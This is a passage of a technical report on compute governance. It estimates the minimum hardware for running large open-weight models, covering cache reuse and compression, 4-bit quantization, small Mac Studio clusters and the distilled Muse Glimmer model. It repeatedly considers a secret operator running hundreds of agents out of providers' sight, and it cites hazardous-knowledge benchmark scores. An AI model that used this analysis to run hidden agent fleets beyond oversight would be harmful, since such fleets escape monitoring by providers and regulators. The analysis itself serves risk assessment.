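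Separating reading from writing adds a delay, because the reading machine has to send its cache to the writing machine. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that this transfer happens only once per request, while the traffic between experts recurs for every token. The transfer time is the size of the cache divided by the speed of the link. For 128,000 tokens over InfiniBand, at 50 GB per second, Llama-3-70B's cache takes 0.84 seconds and DeepSeek-V3's takes 0.18. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit office network, the same transfers would take 34 and 7 seconds.

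### What reusing the cache saves

An agent's next request is mostly text the model has already processed. If the operator keeps the cache, only the new part needs prefill.

Suppose a session starts with 5,000 tokens and each later turn adds 1,000. By the hundredth turn, the input is 104,000 tokens long. An operator who discards the cache after each turn has to process 5.45 million input tokens over the session, about 52 times the 104,000 processed by an operator who keeps it.

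Different users can also share caches when their requests begin with the same text, such as a product's standing instructions. In NVIDIA's design, a router records which chips hold which caches and sends each request to the chips whose cached text overlaps most with it. Caches that no longer fit on the chips move to the server's ordinary memory, then to solid-state drives (SSDs) or network storage.

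Mooncake, the serving system behind the Kimi models, combines a shared store of this kind with separate machines for prefill and decode. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* cites a 525% throughput gain for Mooncake under latency limits. Much of that gain could come from the shared store, and estimates for separation alone are far lower.

Big providers benefit more from reuse across users because they receive more requests with the same beginning. But most of the saving in the invented session comes from reusing the session's own history, which a person with one machine can do just as well. Someone who runs a hundred agents with the same instructions can also share the cache for those instructions among them.

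### Which traffic and models benefit

*Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys, evaluated hundreds of thousands of possible setups. Separating the phases helped most with larger models and with prefill-heavy traffic, meaning long inputs and comparatively short outputs. The paper says large-scale adoption remained limited because there were too many settings to search through and the parts of the system were hard to coordinate.

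It is hard to keep both groups busy. If inputs get longer, the prefill chips fall behind and the decode chips wait for work; if outputs get longer, the reverse happens. Mitra and colleagues therefore stress adjusting the ratio between the groups as traffic changes. An operator with hundreds of chips can do this in small steps. An operator with eight chips and a model that needs two can divide them in only three ways, and perhaps none will suit the traffic.

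In June 2025, the first version of *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) described deployment of separate prefill and decode as limited. By November 2026, *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) called the separation standard industry practice, with support in NVIDIA's Dynamo, vLLM and SGLang. Much of the coordination that once required a specialist team is now part of software that anyone can download.

The gains from separation are moderate. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated several models on specialized AI chips, with outputs of 1,000 tokens. When inputs were no longer than outputs, keeping all stages together worked best for every model. With longer inputs, fully separating prefill, attention and experts gave about 1.5 to 1.8 times the throughput. This fell to 1.27 times when inputs were a thousand times as long as outputs, probably because prefill had become the bottleneck and the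 other chips stood idle.

The position of coding agents on this scale depends on how much of their input is cached. A mean input of 27,000 tokens and a median output of 150 suggest a ratio of 180 to 1, but with cache reuse, only new input counts. If an agent writes 150 of the 1,000 tokens that each turn adds in the invented session, the ratio is about 6 to 1, and the case for separation is weaker than the raw lengths imply.

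### Separating attention from experts

During decode, large batches make the experts more efficient but do little for attention. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) therefore puts the two on separate GPUs. Several groups of attention GPUs, each serving its own users, send tokens to the same expert GPUs, so each expert receives a much larger batch.

The obvious risk is that one side sits idle while the other works. To avoid this, the system divides the requests into micro-batches that go back and forth, so that the experts process one while the attention GPUs process another. With T<sub>c</sub> as the time to send a micro-batch one way and T<sub>f</sub> as the time the slower side needs to process it, the number of micro-batches m has to satisfy:

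m ≥ 2 × (1 + T<sub>c</sub> ÷ T<sub>f</sub>)

Three micro-batches are enough on fast links. In the tests, going from one micro-batch to two multiplied throughput by 1.9, and adding a third raised it by another 10 to 38%.

Zhu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested the system on 64 older NVIDIA GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They used three MoE models of 132 to 317 billion parameters and required at least one token every 150 milliseconds. On the two smaller models, decode throughput per GPU was up to 1.28 times that of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. On the largest model, it was 1.90 times that of TensorRT-LLM and 7.11 times that of vLLM, but the team attributes both competitors' weak results on that model partly to slow traffic between servers and software limitations.

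They also combined two kinds of chip. The H20, which has plenty of memory bandwidth but little computing speed, handled attention, and the L40S, which has cheap computing but slow memory, ran the experts. This produced up to 1.86 times as much output per dollar as TensorRT-LLM on H20s alone. A limit on any single property of a chip is less effective if buyers can mix chips like this.

These results provide little evidence about agents. The median request had 571 tokens of input and 159 of output, and no model had more than 32 experts per layer. The comparison systems ran on one or two servers, without the wide expert parallelism that DeepSeek uses to get large batches.

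Hadidi's simulation optimizes two designs under the same power budget for several future directions in models and chips. The first design separates only prefill from decode, while the second also separates attention from experts. The second had no robust advantage, and most estimates favored the first. The second design's largest lead arose because one more copy of the prefill system happened to fit into the power budget. It also had a modest lead for models with large caches when the experts had to span several small groups of linked chips, but faster or wider links weakened that lead.

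Hadidi says ByteDance reports using the extra separation on nearly 10,000 GPUs, so the company evidently thinks it worthwhile. For most other operators, memory bandwidth probably matters more. In the simulation, doubling bandwidth cut the time per token by 39 to 49%, while doubling computing speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

### Eight chips are enough

Artificial Analysis published the first results of the agent benchmark in June 2026, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Racks served clearly more agents than single servers, both per chip and per megawatt. NVIDIA tuned the setups for its newest servers and racks, while Artificial Analysis itself configured the older H200 and AMD's MI355X and warned that both might have more room to improve. The power figures cover only the GPUs and their memory, not networking or cooling. This probably makes racks look somewhat more efficient than they are, because linking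 72 chips takes extra equipment.

The benchmark has since added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a newer, smaller model. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists a setup that serves it on eight Rubin chips. Four chips on one tray of a Vera Rubin rack do prefill, in two pairs that each hold a copy of the model. The other four, on a second tray, do decode and accept up to 1,023 requests each.

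The chips that exchange expert traffic all sit on the same tray, so the main load between the trays is the cache, which crosses once per request. Two separate four-chip machines with a decent network between them could therefore use the same layout in principle. Nobody outside NVIDIA can reproduce the setup exactly for now, because it relies on software patches the company hasn't published.

Disaggregation thus needs at least two copies of the model, one for each phase. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, that could take as few as four Rubin chips, judging by the pairs used for prefill. The much larger Kimi K3 would need about 12, at six chips per copy. Either setup would take up far less than a rack, although a larger installation can still match the two groups of chips to its traffic more closely.

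None of this raises the minimum hardware requirement either. Artificial Analysis also lists a setup that runs the same model on four GB300 chips without separating reading from writing. Interference mainly occurs between one user's reading and another's writing, and an agent working alone seldom needs to do both at once. A secret operator with many agents would lose some throughput by keeping the two phases on the same chips, but if the simulated gains are about right, it could make up the loss with less than twice as many chips.

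### Caches that barely grow

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also the clearest example of how far developers have shrunk the cache. They have tried several approaches, which save different things.

Sparse attention reads only a limited selection of earlier tokens. This saves time, but Hadidi points out that the full cache has to stay in memory because the next token may need a different selection. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size, but it may lose details from early in the context. Zhao and colleagues named Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention as promising examples in 2025. Compressed attention merges the entries of several tokens into one.

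*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines compressed and sparse attention. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and read only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and read all the entries. At a million tokens, the Pro model's cache is 10% the size of the cache in its predecessor, V3.2, and the smaller Flash model's is 7%. DeepSeek says both are about 2% the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads.

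*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports another fourfold reduction, to 890 bytes per token. The published design makes it possible to check this number. Only four of the model's 40 layers create a long-range cache, and 34 others reuse what those four have stored. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for each token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. An entry contains 512 numbers at 4 bits (256 bytes), their scaling factors (32 bytes) and a key for finding the entry again (68 bytes):

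2.5 × (256 + 32 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

Every layer also keeps a small cache for the latest 128 tokens, but this one doesn't grow with the context.

The cache for a context of 128,000 tokens now takes 0.11 GB, compared with 9 GB for DeepSeek-V3. Sending it between two groups of chips takes about 2 milliseconds over InfiniBand and less than a tenth of a second over the office network. The smaller cache is also easier to store. DeepSeek keeps these caches on SSDs for at least 72 hours so that users can resume old sessions. A one-terabyte consumer drive could hold about 11,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each, compared with 30 for Llama-3-70B.

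The model also needs less compute for prefill, because most input tokens pass through only the first half of its layers. It uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token.

Comparing how many 128,000-token contexts fit on the server and on the rack shows how this affects the advantage of scale. The main part of V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, which take up 276 GB at 4 bits each. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists another 196 billion in Engram, a lookup memory that takes up 196 GB at 8 bits each. Each layer sends each token to six of its 384 experts, so an expert processes an average of 1/64 of the tokens in a batch.

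| Contexts of 128,000 tokens | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Number that fit on eight Rubin chips | 218 | about 16,000 |
| Average tokens per expert | 7 | about 250 |
| Number that fit on a 72-chip rack | 2,268 | about 178,000 |
| Average tokens per expert | 71 | about 2,800 |

An operator would probably hit other limits, such as the computing needed for prefill, long before one server was running 16,000 agents. But memory no longer prevents a single server from running large batches through its experts at long contexts. The rack can still hold more requests, but it benefits much less from them because efficiency hardly improves once the experts are busy.

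The savings may reduce quality somewhat. DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage marginal, based on its own tests. It also acknowledges that V4.1 Flash trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge, a weakness that could matter for some dangerous uses. But this gap may well come from the model's size rather than its cache, and other developers can use the same cache design in larger models.

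With an older design, a long context could take up more memory than the model itself. At a million tokens, the cache would account for about 90% of the memory needed to run Llama-3-70B for one user, and about 17% for DeepSeek-V3. For V4.1 Flash the share is about 0.2%, so someone who wants to run a single agent for days, or a few hundred agents side by side in secret, needs hardly more memory than the weights take up.

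## Muse Spark Open on two to four desktop computers: quantization and small clusters

When the cache is small, the size of the weights mostly determines how much memory a lone user needs. On October 15, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it is the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studios. Apple published its own tests the same day.

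Even the 4-bit version would take 16 RTX 5090 gaming cards to hold. Two Mac Studios are enough because the processor and GPU in each share one pool of up to 512 GB of memory, 16 times as much as the gaming card has. The M5 Ultra chip reads that memory at 1.2 TB per second, two-thirds of the card's bandwidth.

The mixture-of-experts design matters as much as the memory. Apple also tested Mistral Medium 3.5, which has no experts and uses all of its 128 billion parameters for every token. At 8 bits per parameter, one Mac Studio has to read 128 GB for each token, so it can generate at most about nine tokens per second. Muse Spark Open is more than six times as large, but at 4 bits it requires reading only about 25 GB per token, so the limit is about 47 tokens per second.

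### From 1.6 TB to 493 GB

Muse Spark Open's native format uses 16 bits per weight, or 1,632 GB in total. Apple ran the model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format that NVIDIA designed. NVFP4 stores each weight as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and each block of 16 weights shares a scaling factor that multiplies these values to fit the block's range.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.09. The scaling factor is then 0.09 ÷ 6 = 0.015. The computer divides each weight in the block by this factor and rounds the result to the nearest allowed value.

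| Original weight | Divided by 0.015 | Nearest allowed value | Weight the model then uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.0900 |
| 0.050 | 3.33 | 3 | 0.0450 |
| −0.020 | −1.33 | −1.5 | −0.0225 |
| 0.003 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The errors are large for individual weights, around 10% in the middle rows, and the smallest weight rounds to zero. A model can still work because each result is a sum over thousands of weights, and many of the errors cancel.

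The blocks are limited to 16 weights so that an outlier makes the rounding less accurate for only 15 others. If one weight in the block were 0.9, the scaling factor would have to be 0.15. The weight of 0.05 would then become 0.075, and the weight of −0.02 would become zero.

Each scaling factor takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per weight. At 4.5 bits each, 816 billion weights would take 459 GB, but Apple gives the size as about 493 GB. The extra 34 GB probably comes from weights kept at higher precision. If those are stored at 16 bits, there are about 24 billion of them, or 3% of the model.

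The next table shows what each level of precision means for a buyer. It uses the $22,299 price of a 512 GB Mac Studio reported in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026). The 3-bit row is hypothetical and assumes the same half-bit overhead for scaling factors. The last column divides one machine's bandwidth by the data read per token.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Fewest 512 GB Macs | Price | Ceiling at one machine's bandwidth, tokens per second |
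|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 4 | $89,196 | 14 |
| 8 | at least 816 GB | 2 | $44,598 | 29 |
| 4 (NVFP4) | 493 GB | 2 | $44,598 | 47 |
| 3 | about 360 GB | 1 | $22,299 | 65 |

Four Mac Studios have enough memory for the full 16-bit model, so it can run on desktops without quantization. Quantization halves the price and roughly triples the speed limit. Going from 8 bits to 4 doesn't reduce the number of 512 GB machines needed, because the 4-bit weights leave only 19 GB free on a single machine, too little for the model's intermediate results and everything else the computer has to store. A 3-bit version would fit on one machine, halving the price again.

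### What the rounding costs in accuracy

Whether anyone would want the 3-bit version depends on how much ability it loses. Apple measured waiting time, writing speed and power, but not accuracy. Losses at 4 bits are usually small on short test questions. They tend to grow quickly below that, because a 3-bit weight can take only eight values and a 2-bit weight only four.

Scores on short questions are a poor guide to performance on long tasks, though. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to finish a task, and the original model makes a mistake it can't recover from in 0.1% of steps. The agent then finishes 82% of its tasks. If rounding raises the error rate to 0.2%, it finishes 67%, so it fails nearly twice as often. A test of a few hundred separate questions would almost certainly miss that increase in the error rate.

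These rates are invented, and a real agent can often notice and repair its mistakes. An operator who can tell success from failure can also try again. If each attempt has a 67% chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time. A moderate loss of accuracy therefore mainly slows down someone with a hidden cluster and a checkable goal, such as a working program.

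Meta did try long tasks run entirely on the desktop machines. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon, and completed a full build. It also operated a video-editing program, reviewing footage frame by frame to find the strongest moments. The local version can evidently do such work, but companies choose which demonstrations to publish, and Meta gave no failure rate or comparison with the 16-bit model. Two 512 GB machines could also have held an 8-bit version, so the demonstrations are only weak evidence of how well the 4-bit version works.

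### Linking the machines

The simplest way to use two Macs is to split the model by layers. Apple says this requires only minimal changes to a program but, as with data-center chips, it adds memory without increasing speed for a single user.

Splitting every layer across the machines increases speed, because each of four machines reads only about 6 GB per token instead of 25 GB. But the machines have to combine their partial results several times in every layer.

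Each transfer moves very little data. If the intermediate result is as long as DeepSeek's, about 7,000 numbers, it takes up 14 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number. Thunderbolt 5, the cable that connects the Macs, carries up to 80 gigabits per second and could transfer that in under 2 microseconds. The slowdown comes from the delay before each transfer starts, which recurs hundreds of times per token.

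Before macOS 26.2, linked Macs exchanged data as if over an ordinary network, with every message passing through the network controller and the main processor. Apple then enabled remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer write directly into another's memory. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that this cut the delay by 99%. The test cluster of four Mac Studios with the older M3 Ultra chip ran Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, at 5 tokens per second over the standard connection and 25 with RDMA.

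The time per token fell from 200 milliseconds to 40. If the entire saving came from cutting the delay by 99%, the delay fell from about 162 milliseconds per token to less than 2. Nearly all of the remaining 40 milliseconds would then come from something else, so a faster cable would hardly help.

The software is free and fairly easy to obtain. Apple offers JACCL, an open-source library that sends data between Macs over RDMA and combines their results. Apple's MLX framework runs the model on top of JACCL. A separate open-source program, Exo, does most of the setup. The user plugs the machines into each other, opens Exo on each one and downloads a model.

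Keeping such a cluster running can take more patience. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* describes Geerling's 2025 test of four M3 Ultra machines. When a supercomputer benchmark ran over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both linked Macs crashed and restarted after about a minute. No remote command could start a system upgrade, so Geerling used screen sharing to click through the upgrade on each machine. A group with four machines can live with these problems, though they are a nuisance for a company with a hundred.

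### 36.73 tokens per second, and a ceiling of 189

Four Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips generated 36.73 tokens per second with a context of 8,192 tokens, using sliced layers, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026). That is well above reading speed. KMUG adds that going from two machines to four made generation much faster and the wait for the first token much shorter.

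The formula for decode speed gives a much higher limit. The weights take up 493 GB for 816 billion parameters, or about 0.6 bytes each:

42 billion × 0.6 bytes ≈ 25 GB per token

1,200 GB per second ÷ 25.4 GB ≈ 47 tokens per second

Splitting each layer across four machines lets them read at a combined 4,800 GB per second, which raises the ceiling to about 189 tokens per second. The measured speed is 19% of that. Each token took 27 milliseconds, of which reading 25 GB at full bandwidth accounts for only 5 milliseconds.

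Part of the explanation may be that 25 GB is too low. That figure is based on storing the active parameters at the model's average precision, but engineers tend to keep the parts that every token uses, such as attention, at higher precision. If all 24 billion of the presumed 16-bit weights were among the 42 billion active ones, each token would require reading about 58 GB. The ceiling for four machines would drop to about 83 tokens per second, and reading would take 12 of the 27 milliseconds. The true figure is probably between 25 and 58 GB.

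The rest of the time goes to work that more bandwidth doesn't speed up. In Erdil's model, each sliced layer requires four exchanges, so a model with 60 layers would need 240 exchanges per token. At 20 microseconds each, including the wait for the slowest machine, that adds about 5 milliseconds. Each machine also has to launch thousands of small pieces of work, the fixed overhead that held back the H100 in Chen's tests. Slicing a model over four machines, like making the chip faster, shortens the reading time but leaves the fixed overhead the same.

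This suggests that the software can still improve. Tom's Hardware tested large models on a single M5 Ultra in November and also found that they needed model-specific settings to run well (*Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*). A better program nearly doubled the speed of GLM-5 for one user on eight data-center chips. A similar gain on the Macs would bring Muse Spark Open to around 70 tokens per second without new hardware.

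Even at the current speed, the cluster can generate 3.2 million tokens a day, compared with 1.7 million for the hypothetical $10,000 desktop in the first section. The cluster costs about four times as much for less than twice the output, but it shows that generating a few million tokens a day with a very large model no longer requires a data center.

The setup also uses little electricity. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts per machine when running Mistral Medium 3.5 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, not Muse Spark Open. If the machines draw about the same power with the larger model, four of them need 1.2 kilowatts, as much as a small space heater, and can share an ordinary wall outlet.

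### Long inputs

How quickly a machine reads a long input depends on its computing speed, where desktops are furthest behind data-center chips. The M5 Ultra's matrix multiplication circuits narrowed the gap, and linking machines helps further. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that when several Macs shared the work, the first token arrived up to 1.8 times sooner on very large contexts.

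A rough calculation shows how long the wait might be. Not counting attention, each input token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 84 billion in total. Suppose for illustration that the cluster sustains 100 trillion operations per second, a twentieth of one H100's peak at 8 bits.

| Input | Reading time at 100 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.8 seconds |
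| 8,192 tokens | 7 seconds |
| 65,536 tokens | 55 seconds |
| 1 million tokens, the model's maximum | 14 minutes |

The longest inputs would take longer than this calculation implies, because the computation for attention grows faster than the length of the input. Someone who gives the model a whole book or a large code base would wait far longer on desktop computers than with a data center.

The weakness at long inputs matters much less for an agent that works through a long session, provided the software keeps its cache. The previous section's hypothetical session grows by 1,000 tokens per turn for a hundred turns. At the assumed speed, reading takes about a minute and a half in total if the machine keeps the cache, and 76 minutes if it rereads everything at each turn. Writing 150 tokens per turn adds seven minutes over the session, so with a working cache the agent spends more time writing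 than reading.

Other agent workloads involve more prompt processing. Tom's Hardware used AgentPerf-Local, a desktop test from Artificial Analysis that replays recorded agent sessions, and notes that prompt processing makes up most of the test's work.

Owners of small clusters can also separate reading from writing, as data centers do. EXO Labs, the company behind Exo, connected an M3 Ultra Mac Studio to NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. The Spark read the input and the Mac wrote the output, which is the phase each does better. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* reports that this made the system 2.8 times as fast on an 8-billion-parameter model with an input of 8,192 tokens. The benefit is probably smaller now, since the M5 Ultra reads inputs several times faster than the M3 Ultra.

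### Several users at once

A cluster of four 256 GB machines has enough memory for many users' caches, with about 530 GB left after loading the 4-bit weights. But serving many users at once is difficult because different users need different experts. If Muse Spark Open's experts were like DeepSeek's, generating text for 32 users at once would require about 64% of the experts at every step. The machines would have to read about 315 GB per step, compared with 25 GB for one user.

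At 4,800 GB per second, that allows at most 15 steps per second. Each user would get up to 15 tokens per second, and the whole cluster would generate up to 490. Its real output would be lower, although users would share some of the fixed delays that slow it down for one person. By comparison, one B200 server generates about 59,000 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 in the MLPerf test without deadlines.

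As a result, tokens cost far more on desktop machines than in a datacenter. Four 256 GB machines cost about $43,200. If they serve one user continuously for three years, the hardware costs about $12 per million tokens, plus $1.40 for electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a GB200 rack ran DeepSeek-R1, which has slightly fewer active parameters than Muse Spark Open, for about 4 cents per million tokens at 25 tokens per second per user.

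The cluster saves money only if its owner can keep many agents busy on it for years. It also makes sense for people who want to experiment with the weights or keep their work hidden from a provider.

### Memory prices

This equipment has recently become more expensive. In March 2025 a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip, 512 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage cost $9,499. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* reports that the M5 Ultra equivalent costs $12,800 more. It puts the price of the extra memory at $37 per gigabyte, up from less than $10, and cites an estimate that memory costs rose by roughly 350% in a year.

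Apple stopped selling the 512 GB version of the M3 Ultra in March 2026 and the 256 GB version by May. The 512 GB option returned in late October, with delivery promised for late November or early December. By November 10, buyers of the new Mac Studio faced a wait of 13 to 15 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware.

The highest-capacity memory has become especially expensive. On the top M5 Ultra, going from 96 GB to 256 GB costs $4,000, and going from there to 512 GB costs another $11,500. That leads to an odd result for Muse Spark Open, which Meta's setup guide supports on either two 512 GB machines or four 256 GB machines:

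| | Two with 512 GB | Four with 256 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Price with 1 TB of storage each | $44,598 | $43,196 |
| Total memory | 1,024 GB | 1,024 GB |
| Combined bandwidth | 2.4 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second |
| Ceiling with sliced layers, tokens per second | 95 | 189 |

The four smaller machines cost slightly less and have twice the bandwidth and computing power. Their only drawback is that they can't be expanded as far, because four machines is about the practical limit for a cluster. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* explains that no switch existed for Thunderbolt 5, so the Macs had to connect directly to one another. Geerling's test also used four Macs.

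Voorhees expects that hardware only businesses can afford today may reach more consumers sooner than most people think. Over the past year and a half, however, the minimum hardware has become more expensive. In March 2025, before Muse Spark Open existed, two M3 Ultra machines with enough memory for its 4-bit version cost about $19,000. With the layers split between them, their bandwidth would allow up to 32 tokens per second. The cheapest configuration that Meta supports now costs more than twice as much, so the price of the minimum hardware depends on the memory market as well as on software progress. If memory becomes cheap again, that price could fall quickly. Buyers can also look for second-hand machines that Apple sold before the shortage.

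### NVIDIA's and AMD's small machines

The main alternatives are NVIDIA's DGX Spark and computers built around AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (Strix Halo). Both also let the processor and GPU share memory, but each has at most 128 GB, so it takes four of either to match the memory of one 512 GB Mac Studio.

Their memory is also slower. The Spark reads 273 GB per second, less than a quarter of the M5 Ultra's bandwidth. TokenFeed's *Memory bandwidth is the law the hardware benchmarks agree* summarizes a hobbyist's three-day comparison of four machines. It gives roughly 256 GB per second for Strix Halo and reports that writing speed closely followed bandwidth. The source is thin, but its result matches the formula.

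| Machines for Muse Spark Open at 4 bits | Total memory | Ceiling split by layers | Ceiling with sliced layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mac Studios, M5 Ultra, 256 GB | 1,024 GB | 47 | 189 |
| 5 DGX Sparks | 640 GB | 11 | 54 |
| 5 AMD AI Max+ 395 computers | 640 GB | 10 | 50 |

The last two rows are calculations. Holding the weights with some memory to spare would take at least five machines. If these clusters fell short of their speed ceiling by the same percentage as the Macs did, they would generate about ten tokens per second with sliced layers. That is slow for conversation but fast enough for an agent that works overnight.

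The memory shortage affects these machines too. NVIDIA has introduced a cheaper DGX Spark with only 64 GB of memory, which makes large models harder to fit. Its GB300 DGX Station, a desktop computer with 748 GB, went on sale for about $91,100, according to a TechRadar headline. One Station could hold the 4-bit Muse Spark Open, for about twice the price of the four Macs.

Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each cost nearly as much as the DGX Station but have 2,048 GB of memory in total. That is enough to hold Kimi K3's 1,490 GB of weights, which don't fit on a server with eight B200s. The weights of even the largest open-weight models now fit in computers that anyone can buy from Apple, though the cluster would run Kimi K3 far more slowly than a data-center server could.

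## Muse Glimmer on a single graphics card: distillation and the lag behind the frontier

The cheapest Mac cluster that Meta supports for Muse Spark Open costs about $43,000. On August 10, 2026, two months before releasing that model, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that runs on one gaming card. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of the company's larger, closed flagship model, Muse Spark.

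Millions of homes already have gaming cards. If models that fit on them come close to the frontier soon enough, a dangerous model could run on hardware a teenager owns.

### 17 GB of weights, 20 million tokens a day

Meta's model card on Hugging Face, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists two versions quantized to roughly 4 bits. One takes 16.8 GB and is meant for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory, and the other takes 19.7 GB and is meant for cards with 32 GB. Across 15 benchmarks, Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% for the smaller version and 0.2% for the larger. These averages could hide a bigger loss on long tasks, but they are more information than Apple or Meta published for Muse Spark Open.

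The cache is small too. Three out of every four layers look back only 2,048 tokens, so just 13 of the 52 layers store the whole context, with two key-value heads of 128 numbers each:

2 × 13 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 13,312 bytes per token

A context of 131,072 tokens takes 1.7 GB, and the other 39 layers add less than 0.1 GB. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a matching figure of 1.8 GB. The smaller version and a full context therefore need under 19 GB, which leaves room on a 24 GB card for the part that processes images.

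Muse Glimmer has no experts, so every token requires reading all 16.8 GB of the model. The RTX 5090 can read that much about 107 times per second, but Meta measured 74.9 tokens per second. Adding a small drafting model, which proposes up to 15 tokens at a time for the main model to check, raised the average to 233 tokens per second. On a MacBook with an M5 Max chip, drafting raised the speed only from 27 to 50 tokens per second, probably because checking many tokens at once requires more computing power than the laptop has available, though Meta also used different software there.

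At 233 tokens per second, one card writes about 20 million tokens a day, six times as many as the cluster of four Mac Studios. If a few million tokens of expert help were enough for a catastrophe, a single card could easily produce that many, so the remaining question is whether the help would be good enough.

### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary training, it learns from text written by people, which has one right answer at each position. In distillation, it learns from a larger model, often called the teacher, and this can happen in two ways.

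The simpler way is to have the teacher write many answers and train the smaller model, the student, on them as if they were ordinary text. This requires only the teacher's output, so a paying customer of a closed model can do it with or without the developer's permission.

The other way uses the teacher's probabilities. The student tries to match all of them at every position, which means making this quantity as small as possible:

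loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The following invented example compares two students on the word after "Take this medicine".

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| twice | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| with | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Loss on a single text that continues with "daily" | | 0.69 | 0.22 |
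| Loss against the teacher's probabilities | | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Student A matches the teacher exactly but scores worse on the single text because B happened to give "daily" a higher probability. Comparing both students with the teacher's probabilities shows immediately that A is better, while text alone would show this only after many samples. Meta owns Muse Spark and could use either method, but outsiders usually get only the text.

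Epoch AI, a research group, collected data in 2025 that give an idea of how much distillation can add. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained it on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the distilled model scored 62%, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wide range of subjects, the score rose only from 70% to 74%.

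Part of the gain comes from the student learning to reason at length before it answers, which uses more tokens. The uneven result fits a common view of distillation, that a student can learn the teacher's way of working fairly easily, but a small model has less room in its weights to store facts.

### What Muse Glimmer kept and what it lost

The scores of Muse Glimmer and its teacher follow a similar pattern. *Muse Spark* gives Meta's figures for the teacher, and *Life After Llama* gives those for version 1.0.

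| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA: finding answers on the web | 74.6 | 74.8 (version 1.0), 90.3 (version 1.3) |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 22.0 | 39.9 (version 1.0) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: work on a command line | 51.7 | 88.8 (version 1.3) |
| GDPval-AA v2: professional tasks, Elo rating | 953 | 1,615 (version 1.2) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, August 2026 | 35 | 57 (version 1.2) |

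The comparison is rough because Meta kept improving the large model through 2026, the testers used different setups, and Muse Glimmer answered only the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Still, the small model matches version 1.0 of the large one on tests where it can look things up, but scores little more than half as high on tests where it must rely on knowledge stored in its weights.

The largest gap is in professional work, where the small model is 662 Elo points behind. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer its work about 2% of the time.

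Artificial Analysis also found that when Muse Glimmer doesn't answer a factual question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 82% of the time instead of declining. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B is 49%, although the two models have about the same level of factual knowledge. Muse Glimmer's tendency to guess would be a serious handicap for a novice who wanted help with something dangerous and couldn't check the answers.

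Meta tested Muse Glimmer directly for dangerous knowledge, and the model card on Hugging Face compares the results with those of Kimi K3, a model more than 90 times as large. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% and Kimi K3 scored 89.1%. On VCT, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments, they scored 37.0% and 48.0%. So Muse Glimmer nearly matches Kimi K3 on textbook knowledge but does worse on troubleshooting, which is probably closer to what an attacker would need.

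Meta rates Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" and considers the release unlikely to enable new threats, since larger open-weight models are more capable. This doesn't account for hardware, because someone with one gaming card can't run Kimi K3. But the release changed little even for that person, since other small models did about as well as Muse Glimmer on these tests and Google's Gemma 4 31B did better on VCT.

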